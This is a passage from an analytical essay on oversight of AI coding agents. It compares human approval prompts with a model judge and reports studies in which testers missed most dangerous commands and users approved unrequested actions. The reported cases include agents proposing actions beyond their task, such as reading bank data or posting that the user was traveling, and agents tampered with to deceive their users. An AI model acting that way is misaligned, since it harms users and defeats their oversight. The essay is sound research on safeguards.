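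A reviewer's attention helps only if the prompt shows what the action will do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A model judge that sees only the command can't tell what the script will do either.

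The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer see prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and without a judge, actions in those sessions would run unreviewed.

### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

The best evidence on whether people catch dangerous commands comes from Anthropic's August experiment, which put a dangerous command in a permission prompt in each of 1,053 coding sessions. Anthropic hired a tester for each session through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered.

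The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked 137 of the same commands, auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode gave the same verdict on 247 commands, or 23.5%. Chance agreement is 21.6%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.02. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers blocked and 88% of those they approved, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is low because the testers blocked few commands and auto mode blocked most. At those block rates, it could not have exceeded 0.04 even if auto mode had blocked every command that a tester blocked.

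McNemar's test addresses a different question. Kappa measures whether two raters block the same cases, while McNemar's test checks whether one blocks more often than the other. It uses only the cases on which they disagree, as in the earlier comparisons of matched pairs. If the testers and auto mode were equally likely to block, the 806 disagreements should split about evenly. The test statistic is

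(800 − 6)² / (800 + 6) = 782,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, even if the study used only a modest number of distinct commands.

These results show that human verdicts can be poor reference labels. If an evaluator treated the testers' approvals as correct, auto mode would appear to have wrongly blocked 800 of 910 acceptable commands. A judge that allowed everything would match the testers' verdicts 86% of the time and appear far better than auto mode.

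Treating user approvals as correct labels introduces less error when an evaluator uses them only to estimate how often a judge wrongly blocks ordinary requests, as Trębacz and colleagues did. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users approve 86% of the dangerous requests, and the judge would block 90% of the ones users approved. Those correct blocks would be counted as false blocks, but they would add only about 0.08 percentage points to the measured false-block rate, which was 0.9% for Auto-review.

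Fatigue explains only some of the testers' misses. Even early in a session, they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands and missed about 83%. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

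### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than they would on their own machines, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Their experience is also unclear, because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers while the accompanying chart calls them developers.

More seriously, the experiment measured only misses, for both the testers and auto mode. A gate that blocked every command would have been right in all 910 cases where it and the testers disagreed. Auto mode's low false-block rate in March makes indiscriminate blocking unlikely, but that figure comes from other commands and an earlier version of the judge. To compare fairly how well the testers and auto mode distinguish commands that should be blocked from those that should run, an evaluator would need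 the miss rate and false-block rate of each on the same commands.

Comparing the two on clearly dangerous commands also favors the model judge. Auto mode's judge tends to recognize danger but misread whether the user consented, which the user herself knows. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions can't be used to measure how much better people are at judging consent, because a person had noticed every one of them.

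Anthropic, which makes auto mode, commissioned the study and does not list the commands used in it. No outside team appears to have repeated the study. Still, none of these problems easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points on obvious dangers. The study is good evidence that auto mode catches far more of these dangers than people who click through prompts do, but it provides little evidence about people who read every command.

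### Whether better prompts would help

Human reviewers might do better with better-designed prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes older research which found that few users read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, but that how well security warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested warnings on 303 people who were using agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate. The researchers had tampered with the agents to make them deceive their users. Most participants noticed nothing wrong, whichever warning they saw. The share who did notice was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every response, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under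 all three warnings. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the precision of these figures is uncertain. The participants were also checking an agent's work, which is a different task from approving individual commands.

Users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents often offer a model reviewer as the only alternative to asking the user, and that users may have little or no control over that reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared model review and asking the user with rules that users wrote themselves.

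The 113 participants had no software background. They supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

| Design | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
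| Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model in the second design sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and participants then approved them 46% of the time. If the gate had blocked every action it sent to the user, it would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions the task required. Seven actions are too few to estimate the model's miss rate, but the results show that a correct warning can lose much of its benefit when a person makes the final decision.

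Users' own rules gave weaker protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, users had approved 133 at a prompt. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two unrequested actions without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants' rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than approving each action did, by about 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

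Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who accepts $12 travel insurance after reading a clear prompt has authorized it, even though it was not part of the original task. Unlike a judge's approval, a user's approval can therefore change the correct verdict. This applies only if the user understood the request, so a tester who clicks past a destructive command without reading it has not meaningfully authorized it.

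Yan's participants blocked about 60% of unrequested actions when asked to approve each action, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The two studies used very different actions, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone. But Yan's participants had more reason to keep reading, because the prompts described each action in plain language, the sessions lasted only 18 actions, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested.

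Reducing the number of prompts may help too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes steadily less reliable. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the gate sent only 64% of actions. The result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. If their figures apply elsewhere, preventing fatigue would raise the share of dangerous commands that people block from about 5% to 17%, still far below auto mode's 89%. Claude Code's sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, but it also enforces file and network limits that don't depend on anyone's attention.

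### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic studied flagged sessions from real use in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend on how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, and serious harm occurs in 63 of each. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions involve serious harm. One possible cause of such a difference is that actions the judge had already blocked also triggered flags. Differences in flagging could also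 hide a larger advantage for auto mode. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't check this or calculate confidence intervals.

The two groups of users may also have been doing different work. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and Anthropic had advised against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done more of their production work in manual mode, and mistakes in production work were more likely to count as serious.

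The grading could also favor auto mode. The judge sometimes wrongly classifies an action as one the user asked for. If the grading model makes the same error, it will leave the resulting harm out of the 2.4%. A more convincing study would randomly assign sessions to the two modes, sample both flagged and unflagged sessions, and have people grade the harm without knowing which mode was used.

### Review for high-stakes changes

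In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A user can follow this advice and keep the judge, but her own review adds little if she approves commands by habit. In the tester study, blocking a command whenever either the tester or the judge (auto mode) objected would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A reviewer who caught 80% of the judge's 116 misses would have raised it to about 1,030.
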